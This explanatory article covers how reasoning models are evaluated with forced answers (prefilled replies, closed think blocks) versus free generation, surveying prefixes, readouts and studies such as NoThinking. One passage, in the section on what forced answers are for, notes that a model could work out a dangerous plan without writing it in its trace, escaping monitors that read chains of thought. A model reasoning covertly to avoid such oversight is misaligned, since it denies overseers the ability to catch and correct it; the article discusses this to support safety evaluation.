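# Forced answers and free generation in the evaluation of reasoning models

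## What is a forced answer, and how does it differ from free generation?

A language model is a program that continues text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this reasoning the trace, or the chain of thought, and on a hard problem it can be many times longer than the answer.

To find out what the trace contributes, researchers test the model without it. They can ask for the answer alone, but the model may still reason in writing. They can instead force the answer by writing its opening, such as "The answer is", into the model's reply, so that the model has to continue from there. The ordinary alternative is free generation, in which the model writes as it chooses until it finishes. The same model can score very differently in the two modes, and researchers use the difference to argue that written reasoning was or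 wasn't necessary. Whether that argument works depends on what the two scores measure, and explaining this requires some background on how a model produces text.

### How a model writes a reply

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model uses the tokens so far to compute the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a given prompt leads to one reply. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities and can produce many different replies to the same prompt.

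The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, it writes all three 36% of the time. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) express the probability of an entire trace this way, and then the probability of an answer given that trace.

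Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run chat models, explains that these models still only continue a sequence of tokens. The software turns the messages into one long sequence and inserts special tokens to show where each party's turn begins. To get a reply, it adds the marker that opens the model's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

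In prefilling, an evaluator puts words after the marker that opens the model's turn. The model computes its next token from them just as it would from its own words, because the sequence doesn't record who wrote which words. Hugging Face gives the example of a user who wants an answer in JSON, a structured data format. The programmer starts the reply with an opening brace and the first field name, and the model fills in the rest.

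Reasoning models usually put the trace in a marked part of the reply, the think block, which closes with an end-of-thinking token, and give the answer after it. Hugging Face explains that when a programmer prefills the answer part, the software closes the think block before the model generates anything, so the model cannot go on reasoning inside it. When the programmer prefills the reasoning part, the block stays open. An evaluator therefore closes the block to get a forced answer, or leaves it open to get a free continuation, in which the model picks up a partial trace (the first part of a trace, cut off at a chosen point) and goes on thinking.

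Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights can be downloaded, controls the whole token sequence and can prefill it freely. Companies that serve models over the internet can refuse to allow prefilling. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 was the only model tested in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) that allowed partial prefilling; Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not. Such restrictions are one practical reason to study forced answers on open-weight models.

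### One question, three answers

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) shows the same model answering one question in three ways. The question is an easy one from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 but cannot remember how, and the model must say what number Remmy should multiply 10 by instead. The right answer is 3/2. The model, an open-weight one from the Qwen family, here reasons in the reply itself rather than in a think block, and every version of the prompt asks for the final answer in a box.

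When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", the model restated the problem, worked through it and gave 3/2 as its boxed answer. The reply was 218 tokens long, and the scorer marked it correct.

The prompt for the requested answer was "Give only the final answer, without any working." The model first wrote that to divide by a fraction you multiply by its reciprocal. It then boxed the same answer, 3/2, after a total of 84 tokens, including the working.

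For the forced answer, the prompt gave the same instruction, but the evaluators also wrote the opening of the box into the reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens. The model used 12 of them to fill the box with 10 × 3/2, which the scorer marked wrong. That seems fair, because the question asked for the multiplier, and 10 × 3/2 is 15, the result of Remmy's division. But the box does contain the right multiplier, 3/2, so it is hard to tell from this reply alone whether the model lacked the mathematics or misread what it had to supply. A wrong forced answer therefore needs some interpretation, though a single example cannot show how often either problem occurs.

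Published studies often rely on requested answers, which also deserve suspicion because a model can fail to comply. Researchers at the Wharton business school, for example, used this wording: "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." Ariel and colleagues found that 29 open-weight models, told to show no working, still answered at length about a third of the time.

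### Two different probabilities

Write q for the question, r for a trace and a for an answer. Under sampling, free generation first draws a trace and then draws an answer in the light of it. The chance of ending up with answer a is therefore an average over all the traces the model might write, in which likely traces count for more:

P_free(a | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

Forcing brings in another object, the answer prefix s, which is the text the evaluator writes into the reply so that an answer must come next. In a reasoning model, closing the think block is part of the operation as well. The quantity is now

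P_forced(a | q) = P(a | q, s)

The formula contains no sum because the model writes no trace. It describes what the model would produce next if its reply already began with s.

Suppose that on some question, 80% of a model's traces start with a sound approach, and the model answers correctly after these with probability 0.95. The other 20% go wrong early, and the model answers correctly after these with probability 0.10. Free accuracy on this question is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78. When the evaluator forces an answer to the same question, the model is correct with probability 0.35.

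The forced accuracy of 0.35 is not a part of the free accuracy of 0.78, so it can't be read as the share that the model "already knew", with reasoning supplying the rest. Free accuracy is a sum over the traces the model does write, and this model hardly ever opens a reply with s. Suppose we added a term for an empty trace followed directly by s. If the model began that way once in ten thousand replies, the term would contribute 0.0001 × 0.35, or 0.000035. Free accuracy would still round to 0.78 even if forced accuracy were 0 or 1. Neither number can be worked out from the other, so an evaluator who wants both has to measure them separately.

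A requested answer, by contrast, follows the first formula. The instruction to give only the answer changes q and therefore the trace probabilities, making very short or empty traces much more likely. But the model can still write reasoning, and its answer is still conditioned on whatever it writes, so the score is a free-generation score for a differently worded question.

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) asked why a model does worse when it answers at once, given that it has the same weights and the same question either way, and reasoning brings in no new data about the world. They compared two estimates from the same model, which they called direct prediction and free generation. Their explanation is that training text is local. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France will not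 usually mention the climate of the capital. A model that has to name that climate immediately therefore has little relevant training text to draw on. If it first writes "Paris", it can combine two facts it has seen many times.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple case, a chain of variables in which the model sees only neighbouring pairs during training. Under the training objective they assume, when the model directly predicts one variable from another that it never appeared with, it gives every possible value equal probability. If the model goes through the variables in between, its estimate is a weighted average of the true probability and that equal probability, which is always closer to the truth than the direct estimate. For example, with two possible values and a true probability of 0.9, the direct estimate is 0.5. If the true probability has a weight of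 0.6 in the average, the stepwise estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. They also trained language models from scratch on synthetic data, and intermediate steps helped only where the data had this local structure.

The missing steps are one reason a forced answer can fall short. Another is that s itself is unusual for the model. A reasoning model has had a lot of practice answering after a finished trace and perhaps very little answering before the trace is finished. Text that a model would not itself have produced at that point is usually called off-policy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with the predictions of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They found that forced answers did worse relative to the probe in smaller models than in larger ones, and they name the off-policy prompt as a possible reason.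 The toy figure of 0.35 alone is not enough to tell whether the cause is the missing steps, the off-policy prompt, or both.

Both quantities can also be measured partway through a trace. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues cut traces at selected points, sample many independent continuations from each point, and record how often each final answer occurs. This is the first formula with the sum taken over possible continuations of the trace. An evaluator could instead append s at the cut and read a forced answer. The two accuracies need not change by the same amount. In the toy case, suppose the opening paragraph determines whether a trace is sound. Free-continuation accuracy then rises from 0.78 to 0.95 after a good opening, while forced accuracy might stay close to 0.35, because the trace does not yet contain the calculation that produces the answer.

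Forced answers can also require much less computation than free generation. Estimating a free accuracy of 0.78 on one question with a standard error of about four percentage points requires sampling around a hundred full replies. A forced answer to a multiple-choice question can take a single step of computation. *STEP* (2026) describes one such procedure, which appends "Final Answer:" to the truncated reasoning and compares the model's scores for the candidate answers at the next position. The saving is large with long traces and thousands of questions, and probably explains some of the method's appeal.

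### What forced answers are for

Evaluators force answers for three purposes, and they need somewhat different things from the number.

One use of forced answers is to measure what a model can do without written reasoning. This matters for safety because developers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading reasoning traces, and reading the trace won't catch a plan that the model worked out without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for testing models without any chain of thought, which it does on 43 benchmarks. For this purpose, the forced score (0.35 in the toy case) is itself the result. If an awkward answer prefix lowers that score, the model looks less able than it is, which is the error a safety evaluator should worry about most.

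Evaluators also use forced answers to track when an answer becomes available during a trace. Boppana and colleagues cut off the traces of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, at successive points and each time prompted the same model to choose among four options. If the forced answer at an early cut already matches the final one, the rest of the trace may have done little to determine it. The evaluator is mainly interested in how the forced answer changes from one cut to the next. An answer prefix that lowers scores equally at every cut therefore distorts the result less than one that lowers them only at early cuts, which would make the answer seem to become available later than it did.

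Forced answers also serve as a baseline for the reasoning gain, which is accuracy with written reasoning minus accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points. In the toy case the gain is 78 − 35 = 43 points. If an answer prefix lowers the model's accuracy by ten points for reasons unrelated to reasoning, it adds ten points to the gain. Using a requested answer as the baseline tends to understate the gain, because any reasoning the model writes uninvited raises the baseline. Ariel and colleagues measured gains against both baselines and concluded that neither isolates the effect of reasoning, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can itself change how some models answer.

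## How is an answer forced, step by step?

Suppose an evaluator has a question with four options and a stored trace of 3,000 tokens, and wants to know what the model would answer a tenth of the way through. Getting a forced answer takes six steps:

1. Choose the point. Here the evaluator keeps the first 300 tokens of the trace and discards the rest.
2. Close the think block with the end-of-thinking token.
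3. Append the answer prefix, such as "The answer is".
4. Cap the output at a few tokens, so that the model has little room to start reasoning again.
5. Read the answer from the text the model writes, or from the probabilities it gives to the four letters.
6. Score the answer, usually against the correct one but sometimes against the one the model gave at the end of its full trace.

Researchers carry out these steps in different ways, and the score can depend on their choices.

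### Choosing the point

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, force the first answer before any reasoning by giving the model an empty think block. They then force another answer after every sentence of the trace, so a 50-sentence trace yields 51 forced answers. Some models also leave the think block empty on their own. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, found that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, did so in 980 of 4,011 responses to olympiad-level mathematics problems.

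Another option is to cut at fixed fractions of the trace. *The Detection—Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) uses nine cuts, from 10% to 90%. This requires a finished trace, because the position of each cut depends on the total length. The same fraction can also leave very different amounts of reasoning. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B's traces ran to about 2,878 tokens with its thinking mode on and 698 with it off, so a cut at 10% keeps about 288 tokens in the first case and 70 in the second.

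Carlon and colleagues instead stop each run at a fixed number of reasoning tokens, the horizon, which they vary from 512 to 16,384. Every question gets the same allowance, but many runs finish before using it up. At 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-14B was still reasoning on only 18.7% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. If a run has already finished, the evaluator can keep the model's answer instead of forcing one. Horizons are also hard to compare between model families because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so 512 tokens may hold more text in one family than in another.

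### Closing the think block

To force an answer from a Qwen3 model, the evaluator only has to insert an end-of-thinking token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models write their reasoning in an "analysis" channel and their answer in a "final" channel, so the evaluator has to close the analysis channel and open the final one.

Some evaluators add a few words to make the cutoff less abrupt when they stop a model's reasoning in the middle of a sentence. Carlon and colleagues tried three endings on Qwen3. The first was the end-of-thinking token alone, and the second put "Based on my reasoning so far, my answer is:" before the token. The third was a longer sentence, also in the model's voice, saying that the user has limited time and that the solution must come now. This last ending follows a procedure that Qwen's developers document for limiting the length of reasoning.

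Wang and Zhu's formula for forced answers has no end-of-thinking token. The answer prefix directly follows the partial trace, so a model in thinking mode has to state its final answer where it would normally still be reasoning. Closing the thinking block first avoids this problem, though the model may continue reasoning in its reply.

### Answer prefixes in use

Two formats recur in the published prefixes. In one, the evaluator writes `\boxed{`, which opens the typesetting command that mathematics benchmarks use to mark the final answer. In the other, the evaluator writes `{"answer": "`, which opens a JSON field.

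| Study | What the evaluators write into the reply | Limit on what the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ariel and colleagues | An opened box | 16 tokens, or 64 on questions with long names as answers |
| Wang and Zhu | "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opened box | The first closing brace, or 64 tokens |
| Boppana and colleagues, for DeepSeek-R1 | The end-of-thinking token and an opened JSON field | One token |
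| Datta and colleagues | The end-of-thinking token, then an opened JSON field, an opened box or the start of a tool call | One token for letters and numbers; a whole search query for search tasks |
| Carlon and colleagues | The closing text only, after a prompt that asks for a single letter | No text at all, or 16 tokens |

The prefix usually continues a format that the prompt has already asked for. Boppana and colleagues tell the model in the prompt to answer in JSON with only a letter in the field. Their prefix then supplies everything up to the opening quotation mark, so only a letter fits next. They chose this wording because it most often led the model to give one of the four letters immediately. That is a sensible test of format, but it doesn't test accuracy, because two prefixes could both produce a letter every time but not the same letter.

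Datta and colleagues apply the method beyond examination questions. In one task, the model must pick a tool, meaning an outside program it can call, from a list. They write the start of the tool call for the model and stop just before the tool's name. For mathematics, they open a box for the answer, but they keep only questions whose correct answer is a single token. This makes the answer easy to read but excludes many questions.

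The wording of the prefix can matter a great deal. Wang and Zhu tried five prefixes and compared each with free continuation from the same partial traces. Free continuation reliably solved 39 to 45 percentage points more of the problems than forced answers got right when the prefix ended in an opened box, and 56 to 94 points more with other prefixes. Part of the difference between prefixes may come from the scoring, since a box also marks where the answer begins and ends for a program. The wording of the prompt seems to matter much less. Ariel and colleagues asked for the final answer in six ways on mathematics questions, and forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%.

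A high limit on added tokens gives the model room for some working, but a low one cuts off long answers and makes the model look worse than it is. Ariel and colleagues raised their limit from 16 tokens to 64 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, because 64 was enough for its longest correct answer. Stopping at the closing brace also helps, since it ends the reply as soon as the box is complete.

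### Reading the answer from text

The simplest readout is to decode greedily up to a short limit and have a program extract the answer. This shows what the model would write after the prefix, but sometimes the program finds no usable answer. When Carlon and colleagues let Qwen3-14B write up to 16 tokens after a forced stop, between 96.7% and 100% of its replies contained a usable letter, depending on the benchmark, horizon and prompt. They counted the rest as wrong.

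To score the extracted text, Wang and Zhu use algebra software to check whether two mathematical expressions are equal, so a correct answer in an unexpected form still counts. They also fixed a bug in how their program removed the appended text, which changed the verdict on 90 evaluations.

Search queries have no single correct wording, so Datta and colleagues let the model write the whole query and then convert it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They count two queries as the same answer if their vectors point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9). They sample the queries instead of decoding greedily, so two forced queries from the same cut could differ by chance.

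### Reading the answer from probabilities

With multiple-choice questions, the model doesn't have to write anything. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The evaluator takes the scores of the option letters at the position where the answer should begin and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of option i, and the sum runs over the options only. Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to about 11.48. Dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the fourth column below.

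| Option | Score | Exponential | Probability among the four options | Probability in the full vocabulary, if the options hold 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 1.3% |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.5% |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.2% |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.1% |

The 0.64 compares A only with B, C and D, because the softmax leaves out every other token in the model's vocabulary, so it doesn't mean that the model is 64% confident in A. If the four letters together hold only 2% of the full distribution and non-answer tokens hold the other 98%, the probability that the model writes A next is 0.02 × 0.64, or about 1.3%.

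The four scores alone cannot show this, because adding the same number to all of them leaves their softmax unchanged. It depends on how they compare with the scores of all the other tokens. In this example, a single other token with a score of about 6.3 would take nearly all the remaining probability. That token might be "Let", the start of "Let me check". Greedy decoding would then write "Let", while the softmax readout would record A with fairly high confidence.

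Carlon and colleagues call the missing quantity the valid-option mass. It is the sum of the options' probabilities in the full distribution:

M = Σ_y p_y, and q_y = p_y / M

They report M alongside the normalised probabilities, and others have good reason to do the same. A high M means the model was about to give an option letter, so the readout describes what it would probably have done. A low M means the evaluator has ranked four continuations that the model was unlikely to write. The ranking may still contain information, since a model could put the correct letter first much more often than chance even when M is small, but calling the top-ranked letter the model's answer would be misleading. M can also differ between prefixes, models and cuts, so a curve of forced accuracy might join an early point where M is 2% to a late one where it is 95%.

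A letter can have several spellings, because many tokenizers have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space in front. The model divides its probability between them. Suppose it gives A 0.10 without the space and 0.30 with it, and gives B 0.35 without the space and 0.01 with it. The most likely single token is B, but adding up the spellings gives A 0.40 and B 0.36, so the answer becomes A. Carlon and colleagues add up all the one-token spellings of each letter before comparing the options.

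This requires access to the scores of the whole vocabulary. Some software returns scores for only the most likely tokens, so an option outside that list has no recorded score. Boppana and colleagues collected a letter's score only if the letter was among the 20 most likely next tokens. Carlon and colleagues also tried a top-20 readout and found the same general pattern as with the full vocabulary, but left it out of their main estimates because its coverage was incomplete. Missing scores are likely to be more common on MMLU-Pro, another benchmark they used, which has ten options per question.

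One way to check a readout is to force an answer after a complete trace and compare it with the model's own answer. Carlon and colleagues found that the letter with the highest probability matched the model's own answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases. This is good evidence that the method reads finished reasoning correctly, but weaker evidence that it works on traces cut early, when the model is not yet ready to answer.

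### Restricting the output to valid answers

In a third readout, the model writes its answer but can only produce a valid one. At each position, the software removes every token that could not continue one of the permitted answers and picks from the rest. Ariel and colleagues did this on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, so that their scorer could read every forced answer.

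Restricted decoding can handle answers of several tokens, but greedy decoding may then miss the most likely answer. Suppose the permitted answers are New York, New Delhi and Paris. The model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.4, and after "New" it gives "York" and "Delhi" 0.5 each. Paris is the most likely answer, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. Greedy decoding still picks "New", the more likely first token, and can then no longer reach Paris. An evaluator with a short list of answers can avoid this by computing the probability of each complete answer.

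Restricting the output to valid options also hides the valid-option mass, which is the total probability the model gave those options. Restriction produces a valid answer whether that mass was 95% or 2%, so evaluators should record it before removing the other tokens.

### Why stored tokens are better than stored text

To force an answer partway through a trace, the evaluator has to feed the partial trace back to the model. Saving the trace as text, cutting it and tokenizing it again can change the tokens, because the same text can correspond to more than one token sequence. For example, a model might write "therefore" as "there" and "fore", while the tokenizer turns the word into a single token. The model then receives a sequence it didn't produce, and every later token moves one place, so a cut at 512 tokens falls at a different point in the text.

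If the cut falls inside a word, the tokenizer may divide the fragment differently or merge its last characters with the start of the answer prefix. Software that treats the end-of-thinking marker as ordinary text may also split it into several tokens, so the model never receives the special token that closes the block. Any of these changes could alter the forced answer, although most are probably small.

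Carlon and colleagues avoid the problem by saving the number that identifies each token. They join the numbers for the prompt, the partial trace and the closing text without converting the trace into words and back. They use some older runs, for which they had only the text, as supporting evidence but exclude them from their main estimates. Stored numbers also make it easier to leave out the final answer, which the model could otherwise copy, when replaying a complete trace. In one check of 2,788 completed GPT-OSS traces, none contained the marker for the final channel.

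The input also includes the prompt before the trace. GPT-OSS has low, medium and high effort settings, which the software writes into the prompt. Carlon and colleagues generated traces at all three settings, but in their main comparison they forced every answer at the medium setting. Any difference in the forced answers therefore comes from the traces, not from the effort setting used to force them.

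### Which models can still be forced?

To force an answer before any reasoning, an evaluator must be able to write the start of the model's reply and prevent the model from thinking first. Open-weight models allow both, and Ariel and colleagues forced answers from a Mistral model with 675 billion parameters. They ran two of their six larger models through outside providers that accept prefilled replies. With a provider, the evaluator doesn't need the hardware to run the model but has less control over how it runs. One provider did not always return the same reply to the same request, even with greedy decoding.

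The method can still be used on some commercial models. Ariel and colleagues were able to switch off Qwen4-Max's reasoning and write the opening of its reply. But they report that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now reason by default and reject requests to switch reasoning off.

Anthropic's newer models allow fewer of these options. Haiku 4.5 accepted prefilled replies, but Opus 4.8 rejects them. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5 let users disable thinking at effort levels up to "high". Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 return an error when users try to disable it, and both also reject a fixed budget of thinking tokens.

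The same update removed a possible substitute for prefilling. On Opus 5, an evaluator could turn thinking off, define a tool whose only input was an answer letter, and require the model to call it. This method resembles the opened tool call that Datta and colleagues use. Opus 5.5 rejects any request that forces a tool call. Capping the output at 16 tokens wouldn't force an answer either, because Anthropic counts thinking towards the output limit, and the model would probably reach it before answering.

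Forcing an answer partway through a trace is no easier. By default, Opus 5.5 returns its think blocks without their text, and Anthropic tells programmers to send the blocks back unmodified when the model is using tools. On accounts opened since the end of August 2026, a request normally fails if anything before a think block has changed since the model wrote that block. Asking the model to copy its reasoning into the visible reply may trigger a refusal. An outside evaluator therefore has no dependable way to obtain a trace, cut it and continue from the cut.

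Anthropic recommends lowering the effort level where programmers used to disable thinking. An evaluator can do this and request only the answer, but this reduces the model's reasoning without eliminating it. Even a one-letter reply doesn't show that the model answered without reasoning, because it may have reasoned at length in a block whose text the evaluator never sees. Effort levels are also hard to compare between versions, since Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 did at the same level. Structured outputs prevent unreadable answers by making the reply follow a fixed format, but they still let the model think first.

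Outside evaluators can get a true forced answer from an open-weight model or a commercial one that still permits prefilling, but the result may not carry over to a newer flagship model. The developers of closed models control the whole token sequence, so they could run the measurement themselves and publish the answer prefix, the readout and the valid-option mass with the score.

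## Does a model stop reasoning when its thinking is closed for it?

Closing a model's think block doesn't by itself stop the model from reasoning. If the evaluator adds no answer prefix and sets no tight length limit, the model can still write a full solution in the rest of its reply. Some of the best-known evidence that reasoning models can do without their traces comes from experiments with this setup.

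### NoThinking

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled the think block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", closed it and let the model write the rest, a method they called NoThinking. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on text from its larger reasoning model, R1. The seven benchmarks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and part of OlympiadBench), programming (LiveCodeBench) and formal proofs that a computer can check (MiniF2F and ProofNet).

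They compared NoThinking with normal thinking using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k replies to a problem is correct. If an evaluator samples n replies and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of n. With four replies, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

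On the two proof benchmarks, NoThinking roughly matched normal thinking at every k and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five, it was behind at k = 1 but caught up by the largest k, which was 16 or 64. Catching up at a large k is only weak evidence of equal accuracy. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its replies, at least one of 64 independent replies will be right about 96% of the time. If it solves the problem in half of its replies, the figure is almost 100%, so a tenfold difference in accuracy barely changes pass@64. The difference may not matter when a proof checker can pick out the correct reply, but most users get one reply and have no checker.

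Ma and colleagues also compared the modes at similar lengths. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal thinking 28.9%. To keep normal thinking within the limit, they cut off unfinished traces, closed the think block and appended "Final Answer:". Normal thinking probably scored lower largely because the model had to answer after partial traces, while in NoThinking it could use its tokens for a short solution. The comparison is a fair test of what a model can do with 700 tokens, but the model was reasoning in both modes.

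In one NoThinking example, from AIME 2024, the model still reasons after its thinking is closed. The problem gives two equations with logarithms and asks for the product xy. The reply took 6,099 tokens with normal thinking and 373 with NoThinking. Although the NoThinking prompt also asked for the answer "directly without any thinking process", the model rewrote both equations, used the fact that log_x(y) and log_y(x) are reciprocals, and worked out that xy = 25. This is chain-of-thought reasoning, written after the think block instead of inside it. On the proof benchmarks, the model can hardly avoid writing steps, because the answer is itself a proof. NoThinking is good evidence that a short solution can often replace a long trace, but it doesn't measure what the model can answer with no written reasoning.

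### An empty block on easy and hard problems

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models to choose whether to think. Its pilot study dropped the inserted sentence and left the think block empty. The study sampled 16 replies per problem from the 7-billion-parameter version of the distilled DeepSeek model on MATH-500, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty. The empty block gave similar accuracy to normal thinking on levels 1 to 3, with slightly higher accuracy on level 1, and thinking clearly helped only on the harder problems.

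The same pattern appears across benchmarks for this model:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, normal thinking | Accuracy, empty block | Tokens per reply, normal thinking | Tokens per reply, empty block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 87.9% | 85.1% | 682 | 283 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 80.6% | 3,674 | 697 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 24.2% | 10,306 | 1,929 |

The gap grows from 2.8 points on GSM8K to 29.3 on AIME, but it measures long reasoning against shorter reasoning, not against a forced answer. AIME answers are whole numbers of at most three digits, so most of those 1,929 tokens can't be the answer itself. Even on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where one letter is enough, replies with an empty thinking block averaged 128 tokens. A true forced answer might score much lower than 24.2% on AIME.

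NoThinking and the AdaptThink pilot both tested open-weight models from early 2025. Newer models were trained differently and may depend on the think block more or less than these did.

### Replies that go back to thinking

A short worked solution is a mild form of continued reasoning. Sometimes the model goes further and returns to the exploratory style of the think block, second-guessing and checking its work. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, used the NoThinking sentence on three models and counted how often this happened. GPT-4.1 first classified the replies, and people checked the ambiguous ones.

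| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 17% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 6% | 51% | 87% |
| QwQ-32B | 26% | 76% | 93% |

These shares may understate how much reasoning the replies contain. Zhu and colleagues looked for signs such as backtracking and verification, so a reply that works straight through a calculation could count as "no thinking".

The increase with difficulty is a problem for evaluators because the method removes the least reasoning where reasoning is most useful. It is also hard to predict which models will keep reasoning. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Zhu and Li (2025), reports that models trained by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for correct answers) often reason when told to skip it, while models trained to imitate worked examples comply. QwQ-32B fits this description. But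 R1-Distill-14B, which learned by imitation, went back to thinking more often than Qwen3-32B, which Zhu and colleagues class as trained by reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, tried to estimate how much of NoThinking's success depends on replies that go on thinking anyway. Across four mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 averaged 86.4% with normal thinking and 84.98% with NoThinking. When they excluded the replies that had gone on thinking, the NoThinking average fell to 74.98%. On AIME 2024, where 42.6% of the replies had gone on thinking, it fell from 73.33% to 46.66%. Some of this drop would occur anyway, because excluding replies leaves fewer attempts per problem, probably fewest on the hardest ones. Still, the large drop on AIME suggests that the extra thinking produced many of the correct answers.

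### A second end-of-thinking token

All of these studies closed the block before the model had reasoned at all. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, closed it partway through a trace. They used two early-exit methods, which save computation by stopping a trace once the answer seems settled. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer when it writes "Wait" and stops the trace if the model is confident enough in that answer. DynaSoR prompts for an answer every 256 tokens and stops when three in a row agree. Koh and colleagues then inserted the end-of-thinking token and let the model write its reply.

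Sometimes the model wrote another end-of-thinking token later in the reply, as if the thinking block were still open. The table gives averages over five benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond). The last two columns give the average length of the text after the block, for an empty block and for a trace that ended normally.

| Model | Second token, DEER | Second token, DynaSoR | Second token, empty block | Tokens after an empty block | Tokens after a full trace |
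|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 2,138 | 769 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0% | 2,903 | 822 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% | 0% | 1,004 | 547 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% | 60.3% | 4,794 | 636 |

Models that closed the thinking block themselves never wrote a second closing token, on any benchmark. When DEER closed the block early for R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, the rate of second closing tokens was low if the exit removed less than a fifth of the trace, and about 40% if it removed more than nine tenths. Evaluators who force answers from early cuts also remove most of the trace, so the higher rate is more relevant to them.

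The text before the second token looks like the reasoning that the exit had removed. In the affected replies of R1-Distill-14B on AIME, again with DEER, the median length was 4,674 tokens before the second token and 463 after it. "Wait" typically appeared 22 times before the second token and not at all after it. The text before it also tended to be longer when the exit had removed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.67 across 168 replies. The model often boxed an answer just before the second token, as it tends to do at the end of a normal trace.

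Koh and colleagues suspected that the model gave too little attention to the inserted token. Attention determines how much each earlier token counts when a model computes the next one. They added a constant to the inserted token's attention score while the model wrote its reply. For R1-Distill-14B the constant was 4, which multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by e⁴, or about 55. With DEER, the share of replies containing a second such token fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average reply shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Boosting other positions, such as the token that opens the block, brought no clear reduction, so the effect seems specific to the inserted token.

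Average accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%, but it fell on the affected items. R1-Distill-14B had originally written a second token on 178 questions. It answered 155 of these correctly at first, but only 135 with the extra attention. The grouping is imperfect, because replies that kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens count as unaffected. Still, the loss is what one would expect if the continued reasoning was making up for the part that had been cut, which is how Koh and colleagues interpret it. With DynaSoR, which cuts more of the reasoning, the intervention lowered the model's overall accuracy from 74.0% to 70.0%.

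Preventing the second token isn't enough to stop the reasoning. When Koh and colleagues blocked it, the average reply grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4%. Using an answer prefix that opened a box straight after the inserted token cut the average to 136 tokens, although it was still 603 on AIME. Without a tight limit, a model can fill the box, carry on reasoning and write another box. Koh and colleagues scored the last box.

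### Does the model treat the inserted text as its own?

A model may carry on reasoning because it can tell that someone else closed the block. Zhu and colleagues found some evidence for this using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Perplexity on the NoThinking sentence was 19% to 42% higher for questions where the model then went back to thinking. But these were also the harder questions, on which a claim to have finished thinking is less plausible whoever wrote it.

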